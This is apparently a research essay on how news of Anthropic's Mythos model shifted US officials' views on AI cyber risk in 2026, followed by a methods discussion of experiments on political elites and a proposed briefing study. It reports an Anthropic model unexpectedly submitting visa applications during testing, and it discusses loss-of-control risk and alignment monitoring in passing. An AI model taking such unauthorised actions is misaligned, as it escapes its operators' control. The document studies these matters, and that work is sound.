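Vance sounded more concerned about AI risk on a call with the heads of the largest AI companies in April 2026. He said models such as Mythos could enable cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to handle such attacks. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, report that a White House briefing contributed to his concern. They attribute the details of the call to people familiar with it, whose interests readers cannot judge, and do not describe what Vance saw at the briefing.

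The call and the Paris speech contradict each other less than they seem to. In Paris, Vance argued about priorities and regulation, and did not estimate how likely a cyberattack was. Models were also much less capable then. Someone who thought in early 2025 that AI could not yet seriously damage a water plant may have been right, and may have changed that estimate when a stronger model appeared. Changing the estimate would be a sensible response to evidence, but it would not mean that Vance now thought the Paris speech was mistaken.

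Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also acted quickly. He and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss what Mythos could do to their industry, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The meeting shows that Bessent was paying attention, but warning banks about threats is part of a treasury secretary's job, and he risked little by doing it. Without a record of his earlier views on AI, the meeting doesn't show that he changed his mind.

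Bessent seems to have influenced at least one colleague, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. She had not usually dealt with AI policy, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that she was receptive to his concerns about the financial sector. In April the two met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss the model. Wiles therefore heard some of the evidence from a trusted colleague, who presented it as a danger to banks.

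Anthropic had an interest in making its model look powerful, but officials could check its claims independently. Platformer reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. The agency could therefore see for itself whether the model found any. It is not clear whether the agency's results reached Vance or Bessent before they acted.

### From talk of mandatory review to the order of June 2

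By early May the administration was considering a formal government review of new models before their release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the process to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Supporters of the administration's earlier policy objected, and other officials played down the idea. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs," according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. His first remark hurt him politically, so it would be good evidence of what he believed if he had not withdrawn it so soon.

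The White House planned a May 21 signing ceremony for an executive order, with technology executives present, but canceled it at the last minute because Trump and senior advisers had concerns and some executives were opposed. Trump signed a slightly different version on June 2. It asks developers to let the government examine powerful models before giving other trusted partners access, and it orders a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also asks the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can coordinate fixes for software flaws.

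The main change from the May draft was a cut in early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Early access was voluntary in both versions. The signed order also disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance approval for AI models, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), on the law firm blog Alston Privacy.

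The cut from 90 days to 30 is better evidence of bargaining than of a change in officials' beliefs. Nobody reported finding in late May that Mythos was less dangerous than officials had thought. CSIS considers the shorter period a likely compromise between officials worried about national security and officials who shared the industry's objections. Officials may also have thought 30 days was long enough to test a model, in which case they gave up little.

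### Two readings of the administration's response

Platformer describes a reversal by the Trump administration, which had scrapped Biden's reporting rules and was now discussing a review of AI models before release. The administration also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. In the column's interpretation, these moves showed that officials who used to sneer at safety concerns had learned that the concerns were justified. The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, which had a stake in whether people believed its warnings.

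CSIS concludes that Mythos changed the administration's overall approach very little. The final order was voluntary, and it opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models for national security risks, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

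These readings differ partly because Platformer published its column in early May, when mandatory review still seemed possible, and CSIS wrote after the order came out. Timing doesn't fully explain the difference, since *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described a major change on the day Trump signed the order. The readings also depend on the baseline. Asking companies for early access is a clear change from January 2025, when the administration was dismantling Biden's rules, but a small step compared with the mandatory review that Hassett had suggested.

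CSIS may also underestimate the effect of Mythos by treating the testing agreements as existing practice. Google, Microsoft and xAI announced theirs only in early May, after Mythos had alarmed the government, so Mythos may have prompted those agreements.

The two accounts agree more about officials' beliefs than about policy. CSIS accepts that policymakers' fears of new models were the main reason for the order. An official can come to believe that AI makes cyberattacks much more dangerous and still oppose regulation. For several officials, the evidence fits this explanation better than it fits the view that they came to support AI regulation or that they did not change their minds at all.

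### Other explanations for the change

Mythos may have sped up a policy that officials were already preparing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. One of its two sources said the work had begun before Mythos came out. Officials also had a practical reason to oppose wider access to Mythos. They worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the new users and the government, which Anthropic denied.

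The people in charge had changed too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had led the administration's work on AI, left earlier in the year, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Bessent, Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross became more influential. Such personnel changes can lead an administration to adopt a new policy even if none of its members has changed their mind. This explanation fits Vance less well, since he held the same office throughout.

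Voters may also have mattered, because public opposition to data centers was growing and the midterm elections were coming. But most Americans wanted the government to regulate AI, according to CSIS, so an administration mainly trying to please voters would probably have written a stricter order.

Lutnick took the most forceful action, signing the letter that briefly restricted two Anthropic models in June after Amazon's report. Axios says the letter effectively created a licensing regime, within weeks of an order that disclaimed any such power. The letter may not show that Lutnick, who had promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, had changed his mind. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and officials might have treated another company more gently on the same evidence.

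### An official who was not persuaded

Sacks drew a different conclusion about Mythos. He said on a podcast he co-hosts that "people are treating this like some existential threat," and that he did not think it was one if everyone used AI tools to strengthen their digital security. He had previously accused a "doomer industrial complex" of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it.

Sacks did not deny that the new models were good at hacking, but he disagreed about the remedy. He told Fox Business that Chinese models and others would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, so Americans needed to start protecting their systems. If foreign models will soon be able to carry out the same attacks, restricting American companies will not keep hospitals safe for long. But early access to an American model could give hospitals and software companies time to fix their systems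 first, which is one purpose of the June order.

Sacks's view of regulation did not visibly change, and as a technology investor he had a financial reason to keep it. Published accounts do not establish whether he attended the White House briefing or saw the same material as Vance. News of the same model seems to have persuaded three officials in one administration that AI-assisted hacking was a serious problem, but they proposed different responses. Vance proposed cooperation, Hassett proposed a drug-style approval process, and Sacks proposed better defenses.

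### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Mythos was evidence about one type of danger, misuse, because Anthropic described what the model could do when a person directed it to. An official can become very worried about misuse without becoming much more worried that AI will escape human control.

The chance that an AI system causes a disaster by itself is the chance that it acts against its operators multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it does. Mythos was mainly evidence about the second number. Suppose an official thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a system will turn against its operators. If the official raises the estimated chance of success from 10% to 50% because of Mythos, the estimated overall risk rises from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. That is five times as high, but the official may still think it too small to worry about.

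Trump's September statements are therefore compatible with the June order. On September 22, he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he said the people warning that AI would "kill us all" had also made false predictions about global warming. This argument was directed at the people giving the warnings, and it was weak because most researchers who warn about AI are not climate scientists. On September 25, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is."

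Secretary-General António Guterres spoke shortly before Trump and cited a new UN scientific report that warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump rejected that conclusion in his speech, but he may not have read the report or received a briefing on it, so the speech does not show how he would judge the evidence.

A week later, on September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing." The accord followed a series of safety failures, including the Hugging Face breach. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and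 industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. His policy preference in September was close to the one he had expressed in Paris, even if his views on the risks to hospitals and water plants had changed.

In October an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that this unexpected behavior prompted the first action by the White House's new AI task force.

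On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for carrying out the accord. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should prevent unexpected access to computer systems and "monitor the alignment of models," meaning whether the models do what their developers intend.

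These measures address a mild form of loss of control, although Trump has publicly dismissed the extreme form. Officials may believe that AI agents will sometimes break into systems they should stay out of, but not that AI could cause human extinction. The companies' promises are also voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord therefore requires little of the administration and is weak evidence of what any official believes.

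### Other cases

The table applies the test to the officials in the Mythos case and to four other accounts, three of them from 2023.

| Official or group | Dated earlier view | Known exposure | Later view | Costly action | Source without a stake | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, on cyber risk | Partly: he spoke about regulation, not cyberattacks | Yes, but its content is unknown | Yes, on the April call | No | Unclear: unnamed people | New advisers and growing public concern |
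| Bessent, on cyber risk | None reported | Partly: he knew about Mythos | Yes, in warnings to banks | No | Mostly: he acted openly | Warning banks was his job |
| Lutnick | Yes, in June 2025 | Partly: Amazon's report reached the government | None reported | Partly: restrictions that he soon lifted | Yes: his signed letter | The dispute with Anthropic |
| Trump, on loss of control | Partly: he opposed AI regulation | None reported | Dismissed the risk | No | Yes: his public speech | No change to explain |
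| Sacks | Yes | Partly: he knew about Mythos | Still opposed new regulation | No | Yes: his own interviews | No change to explain |
| President Biden, 2023 | Partly: he said AI could be dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes: binding reporting rules | No: his aide | Officials were already working on AI rules |
| Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, 2023 | Partly: his government's policy paper | Yes: meetings with company heads | Yes, in a speech | Partly: public money but no new law | Yes: his own speech | He wanted Britain to lead on AI |
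| Officials at a biosecurity demonstration, 2023 | No | Yes | No | None known | No: the presenter had worked with an AI company | Years of earlier biosecurity work |
| Senators invited to Sanders's briefing, 2026 | Not recorded as a group | Yes, for those who attended | No | None known | No: a speaker | Recent incidents and warnings |

The account of Biden's views comes mainly from Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who spoke to the Associated Press when Biden issued his AI order in October 2023. Reed said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone." Biden had seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. He and Reed had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film would have given anyone not already worried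 plenty to worry about.

President Biden told reporters in April 2023 that AI could be dangerous, before the film came out in July. That same July, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was developing an executive order. These dates do not support the common account that the film frightened Biden into regulating AI.

The fake pictures and voices are a more plausible influence on the part of the order that called for methods of labeling AI-generated content, but they do not explain why it also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Biden had also discussed AI with his cabinet, scientific advisers and company executives, and their views may have mattered more than anything he saw on a screen. Reed had helped lead the White House's work on AI, so he had a reason to portray the president as closely involved.

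Sunak's change of emphasis is easier to date because he described his views in public. In March 2023 his government published a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no immediate new law. In May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's statement afterward mentioned existential threats. In a speech that October, a week before hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that people should not lose sleep over this and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

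Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, before he met the company heads, so the meeting cannot explain that decision. The meeting may have made him take extreme risks more seriously, as may the statement on extinction risk published a few days later. He also had a political reason to stress the danger, because hosting the summit gave Britain a prominent role in a new area of diplomacy. Unlike Trump, he accepted that loss of control was possible, but he also preferred not to regulate for the time being.

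Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the biochemist Rocco Casagrande took a small box of test tubes into the White House complex in spring 2023. He told officials that the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had helped him work out what he needed. His company had worked with Anthropic to test whether Anthropic's chatbot could help people make biological weapons.

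The box was probably memorable, but it was weak evidence of how much AI adds to the danger. Casagrande was an expert who could recognize good advice from a chatbot, which a beginner might not be able to do. To measure the chatbot's contribution, researchers would have to compare people who use one with similar people who have only a search engine. Biden's order later included measures on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. The demonstration could have influenced those measures, but biosecurity specialists had recommended such screening for years. No named official's views before and after the meeting are on record, so the account shows that officials saw the demonstration, but not that it changed their views.

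Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a private briefing on September 16, 2026. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Any change in senators' views could therefore have come from Hinton's reputation, Tegmark's advocacy or Cotra's findings. Curi (2026) notes in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Sanders had already proposed legislation to pause AI development, so he does not count as an official who changed his views.

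Tegmark said afterward that lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He was not a neutral judge, because he had campaigned for that outcome for years and had just tried to persuade the senators. Senators who spent an hour at the briefing were probably more concerned than those who stayed away. They had also been hearing for a week about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Sanders cited in his invitation, and some may have made up their minds before they arrived.

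## How far studies of political elites can be trusted

Unlike case accounts, experiments have a comparison group. But political elites, meaning politicians and other senior officials, are few, busy and hard to recruit, which limits what even a careful experiment can show.

### Who answers

In *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, Vis and Stolwijk (2020) compared response rates in 342 surveys from 58 countries. They report that only about 10 percent take part in some surveys of American legislators, while a few surveys of members of parliament have reached 90 percent. After they adjusted for country, survey project and type of politician, response rates were 21 percentage points lower for postal surveys and 23 points lower for online surveys than for face-to-face ones. They found no general decline in response rates between 1987 and 2017.

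A low response rate biases a result only if the people who answer differ from those who don't in a way that affects the result. Vis and Stolwijk cite an experiment in which about 30 percent of US state legislators answered a postal survey and 10 percent an online one, yet both samples were representative. Researchers can check a sample against public records of party, sex and years in office, and give more weight to underrepresented groups. But they can't use public records to check how curious officials are about research, and curious officials may be more likely to answer and easier to persuade. As a partial check, researchers can compare officials who agreed at once with those who needed several reminders. If those who needed reminders are less swayed by evidence, those who never answered may be even less so.

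Samples also tend to include the politicians who are easiest to reach. Vis and Stolwijk found that response rates were 16 points higher for regional and local politicians than for members of the European Parliament, and 18 points higher for candidates for national parliaments, who may hold no office. Researchers often call everyone in a sample elite. In the *Online Supporting Information for How Responsive are Political Elites?*, the term covers everyone from members of Congress to municipal bureaucrats. The remedy is to report results separately by rank and avoid applying findings about town councillors to ministers.

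Staff may also answer surveys for the politician. This is unlikely in Sweden, where most politicians have little or no staff, but it is a serious possibility in the US Congress. Vis and Stolwijk recommend asking at the end whether the respondent is a politician or an aide. An aide's answer can be just as useful, but researchers need to know whose belief they have measured.

### Answers that suit the researcher

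Officials who read a finding and then answer questions about it can guess that the researchers hope to see a change of mind, and may answer to please them. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because only the officials who saw the finding can guess which answer the researchers want.

Researchers can present the evidence separately from the questions, as Hjort and colleagues did in Brazil by using interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited to hear the evidence. They can also tell some respondents which answer they expect. If that barely changes the responses, a wish to please is unlikely to explain the main result. Paying for accurate answers also helps. Vis and Stolwijk describe an experiment in which the payment went to a charity the politician chose.

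Anonymity should make it easier for officials to answer honestly, and it helps researchers recruit them. *Elite Experiments* (2021), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that officials were more willing to take part if researchers promised anonymity, had approval from an ethics board and explained the benefits. However, researchers cannot compare anonymous answers with officials' votes unless someone outside the research team keeps a list linking the two.

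### What researchers measure, and when

Clicks, signatures and citations are weak evidence of what officials believe, so researchers should measure belief and action in the same officials. They should also check that the officials took in the evidence, because otherwise researchers cannot tell whether officials rejected a finding or never read it.

A study's results also depend on when it measures support. In the Southern legislature, members received briefings between the fifth and eighth weeks of a session of about fourteen weeks. According to Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, briefed members began to show more support for the bills around the eighth or ninth week, and the effect grew until the thirteenth. Their officemates' support did not rise until the tenth week or later. Counting signatures on the day of each briefing would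 therefore have shown almost no effect.

Survey experiments can overstate how much evidence changes officials' judgments, because an effect that appears within minutes may be gone by the time of a vote. Asking the same officials again after several weeks and several months would show whether early effects last and whether others appear later.

### Information that reaches the comparison group

Officials talk to one another, so evidence can reach people whom the researchers meant to leave uninformed. Suppose a briefing raises a legislator's support for a bill by 5 percentage points and an officemate's by 4. If half the comparison group share an office with a briefed legislator, average support in that group rises by 2 points. Comparing the two groups would then give an effect of 3 points instead of 5, assuming briefed legislators learn nothing more from their own officemates.

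Researchers can prevent information from spreading between experimental groups by assigning everyone in an office suite, or in a whole legislature, to the same group. That leaves fewer independent units. Purtle and colleagues e-mailed thousands of legislators but had only 50 states to compare. Researchers can instead measure the spread directly, but that takes a large sample. In Coppock's corrected analysis of the New Mexico experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on legislators who had only heard the poll results indirectly ran from −32.5 to +20 percentage points, a range that includes large effects in either direction and no effect.

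### How large an effect must be before a study can detect it

Statistical power is the chance that a study gives a statistically significant result when an effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power at a 5 percent significance level. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no outcome, the smallest effect they can reliably detect is roughly:

smallest effect = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

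Here p is the base rate, the share of the comparison group who take the action anyway, and n is the number of officials in each group. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The 2.8 is 1.96, the number of standard errors an estimate needs to be statistically significant, plus 0.84, which is added so that the estimate reaches that threshold 80 percent of the time.

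With 50 legislators per group and a base rate of 30 percent, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or 9.2 percentage points. The smallest detectable effect is then about 26 points.

| Who takes part | Number per group | Base rate | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US senators | 50 | 30% | 26 points |
| All members of the US House | 217 | 30% | 12 points |
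| All Danish city councillors | 1,222 | 30% | 5 points |
| About 7,300 US state legislative offices | 3,650 | 30% | 3 points |
| The same offices, for a rare action | 3,650 | 2% | 0.9 points |

Even in the last row, an e-mail would have to raise the response rate from 2 percent to 2.9 percent, an increase of almost half, for its effect to be detectable. The formula uses the base rate for both groups. Allowing for the treated group's higher rate makes the detectable effects slightly larger, about 27 points in the first row and 1 point in the last.

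A country has only so many senators, so researchers have to get more information from each participant. Zelizer's first briefing experiment covered 16 bills, and its standard error was 1.7 points. If he had briefed half of the same 76 members on a single bill, the standard error would have been about 6 points. Measuring beliefs beforehand also helps, because researchers can then remove much of the variation unrelated to the evidence.

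### Why small studies that find effects exaggerate them

Suppose a briefing raises support by 5 points, and many research teams each test it on 50 legislators per group. With a standard error of 9.2 points, an estimated increase has to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant, more than three times the true effect. Only about 8 percent of the teams would find a significant increase, and their estimates would average 22 points. A few others would find a significant decrease.

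If journals accept only the significant results, readers will see an effect more than four times too large, even though the teams have done nothing wrong and all their estimates together would average close to 5. Such exaggeration may be common in political science. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, cite an estimate that the average study in the field has only 11 percent power.

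The choice of analysis can have a similar effect. *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (Zelizer 2018) gives two estimates of the staffer's effect in the second year of briefings in the Southern legislature. The estimate is 16.7 points without adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, and 4.4 points with that adjustment. A researcher free to choose between them after seeing the results could have reported the larger estimate, which is nearly four times the smaller one.

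Researchers can guard against selective reporting by registering their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Some journals also accept studies based on their design, before anyone knows the results. Registration also lets reviewers count the registered studies that were never published. Without such a count, a single statistically significant result from a small sample of officials is better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

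### Whether citizens can stand in for officials

If ordinary people responded to evidence as officials do, researchers could avoid most of these problems by studying citizens instead, because thousands of them will take an online survey. Joshua Kertzer tested whether the two groups respond alike in a 2022 analysis of 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on elites and on members of the public or another convenient sample. The groups differed significantly in 24 percent of the 162 pairs of effects he compared, and in 12 percent after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

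Kertzer also matched 1,504 survey questions on foreign policy that American foreign policy leaders and the public had answered between 1975 and 2018. The differences between the two groups' attitudes were much smaller once he adjusted for demographics. Some differences that seem to result from holding power may therefore result from who gets into power.

The effects of evidence on officials and on the public can fail to differ significantly simply because the sample of officials was too small. If the standard error of the estimated effect is 9 points for officials and 3 for the public, it is about 9.5 for the difference between them. The true effects would then have to differ by about 27 points for researchers to detect the difference reliably.

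Many of the experiments also had no clear effect on either elites or the public. Guntermann and Lenz dropped 23 of the effects, mostly because they were placebo tests or had nonpolitical outcomes, and pooled similar ones from the same study. Of the remaining effects, only 28 were significant for the public and 30 for elites. The two groups differed in 7 percent of cases where neither responded significantly and in 63 percent of cases where both did.

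The 63 percent figure probably overstates the gap between elites and the public, because statistically significant estimates from small samples tend to be exaggerated, and an exaggerated effect on elites will look different from the effect on the public. The figure also rests on few cases. Guntermann and Lenz conclude that Kertzer's result survives their checks, but that nobody can be confident of it until there are more experiments whose treatments clearly affected participants.

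A more basic objection is that experience and institutional role may matter even if officials think much like other people. In Christensen and Moynihan's Danish experiments, having to justify an answer seemed to reduce bias among citizens but increased it among councillors, so researchers who studied only citizens would have recommended a remedy that makes councillors more biased. Guntermann and Lenz point to another study, in which citizens expected voters to reject candidates who support political violence, while politicians thought such support might even help.

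In a 2022 review of the field, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon discuss who counts as an elite and how researchers can study "eliteness" without access to elites. One way is to decide which feature of officials is supposed to matter, then find other people who share it. If the feature is education, educated citizens may be adequate substitutes. If it is practice in defending a party's position, researchers could recruit trial lawyers or competitive debaters. But a survey of citizens does not reproduce the influence of a party leader who controls a legislator's committee seat. Citizens are therefore most useful for choosing between versions of a chart or briefing, before researchers test the best one on the few officials available.

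### Deceiving officials and using their time

Naurin and Öhberg (2019), in *Ethics in Elite Experiments*, found that Swedish politicians were slightly more concerned about research practices than citizens were. They asked 1,864 politicians and 3,755 citizens to rate six practices from 1 (very problematic) to 7 (completely unproblematic). Politicians gave an average rating of 3.49, compared with 3.70 for citizens. The study was testing some researchers' assumption that politicians mind experiments less than other people do because they are used to scrutiny.

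Swedish politicians minded survey experiments less than they minded researchers failing to analyze their answers or provide a report. Publishing null results is therefore partly a courtesy to the people who gave their time. The finding may not apply in other countries, since Swedish politicians trust researchers more than most politicians do. It also may not apply to experiments that lie to participants, since the survey item described only giving different information to different people, which is milder.

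In late 2020, researchers e-mailed all 650 members of Britain's House of Commons twice, posing as constituents worried about the economic effects of COVID-19, to test whether a constituent's class, sex, ethnicity or party affected the reply. Their ethics committee made them tell the MPs afterward and let them withdraw (Campbell and Bolet 2021, *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness*). The e-mail that revealed the deception set off public complaints, and 161 MPs withdrew their data.

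If each message took an office five minutes to handle, the experiment used about 108 hours of parliamentary time during a pandemic. Campbell and Bolet regret the timing and the distress to staff, but they defend the method because MPs might not recognize or admit their own prejudice if asked. They also think consent should not be necessary when researchers audit elected officials. Asking first might have changed how MPs behaved, and asking afterward reduced the sample by a quarter.

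This argument for deception is much weaker when researchers want to know whether evidence persuades. They can present true findings under their own names without telling officials their hypothesis. If a study needs invented figures, researchers can label them as such, as the Danish researchers did. Deception that angers a legislature also harms other researchers, who depend on the same few hundred people.

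### Why AI risk is harder to study

In the Brazilian experiments, researchers knew roughly what a well-informed official should believe, because trials had measured how much reminder letters increased tax compliance. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. If a briefing raises an official's estimate from 1 percent to 10 percent, researchers can tell that it persuaded the official, but not whether it left the official better informed.

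The facts also change quickly. ChatGPT came out after Schiff and Schiff ran their e-mail experiment but before they published the results. An incident halfway through an experiment can change what every participant believes. Researchers can limit this problem by briefing both groups in the same weeks, and can repeat the study later to see whether the result holds.

Much of the evidence comes from sources with a stake in the outcome, chiefly AI companies and advocacy groups. Officials have good reason to discount what both say, so a weak response to a company's findings may reflect sensible doubt about the company. Experiments on other topics are too small to show how much officials should discount such evidence.

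Forecasts about extreme risks also cannot be checked yet. Researchers can partly get around this by asking about events in the next few months and scoring the answers. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. An official who gave a 70 percent chance to something that then happened scores 0.09, and one who gave it 40 percent scores 0.36. These scores show whether a briefing improved officials' understanding of what AI systems can do now, but an official who is right about next spring's cyberattacks may still be wrong about human extinction.

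### A study that researchers could run

A useful experiment would recruit about 800 US state legislative offices, with the same named member or aide in each office answering throughout. That number is ambitious but realistic, since a telephone survey in 2012 reached 862 state legislators. Participants would consent to research on briefings about AI and would receive no false information.

Half the offices would get a 20-minute video briefing on a real test in which an AI agent tried to break into a practice computer network. The other half would get a briefing of the same length on how AI bills pass through committees. Offices that share a suite would go into the same group. Four briefers giving five briefings a day could finish in eight weeks.

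Within the first group, the researchers would randomly vary who gave the briefing and how many of the agent's attempts at a test it covered. The briefer would be either a nonpartisan legislative analyst or an employee of the company that made the model, and both would read the same script. The results would cover either the first 4 attempts or all 40. The researchers would choose a test in which the agent succeeded in 3 of the first 4 attempts and 30 of all 40. At the end, they would send every office the full results.

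Participants would estimate how many of the agent's next 100 attempts would succeed. This question has a Bayesian benchmark, although the larger risk does not. If someone starts out thinking every success rate is equally likely, their best estimate of the rate after seeing the results is (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2). That is 4 ÷ 6, or 67 percent, after 3 successes in 4 attempts, and 31 ÷ 42, or 74 percent, after 30 in 40. The researchers would ask participants about their starting beliefs and adjust each person's benchmark to match.

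The researchers would also ask participants to estimate the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a state agency within six months and the chance of a catastrophe from AI over the long term, and to say how much they support a specific reporting rule. Everyone would answer before the briefing, later the same day, and again six weeks and six months afterwards. The researchers would record who asked for a second briefing or a draft bill, and would publish the results whatever they were.

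Suppose individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and answers before and after the briefing have a correlation of 0.7. With 400 offices per group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 3.5 points between briefed and unbriefed offices. Comparing the two messengers, or 4 attempts with 40, would leave 200 offices on each side, so the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 5 points. That is still less than the 7 points between 67 and 74 percent. For an action that 10 percent of offices would take without a briefing, the smallest detectable effect would be about 6 points. Dropouts and shared suites would make all of these detectable differences somewhat larger.

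If officials correctly raised their estimate of the agent's success rate but not their estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe, they would have understood the test without accepting what advocates infer from it. If they discounted the evidence when it came from the company's employee but not when it came from the analyst, the obstacle would be its source. The study would be too small to measure effects on votes on a contested bill. It would also miss offices that refuse to spend 20 minutes on AI, so the researchers should report how many refused.
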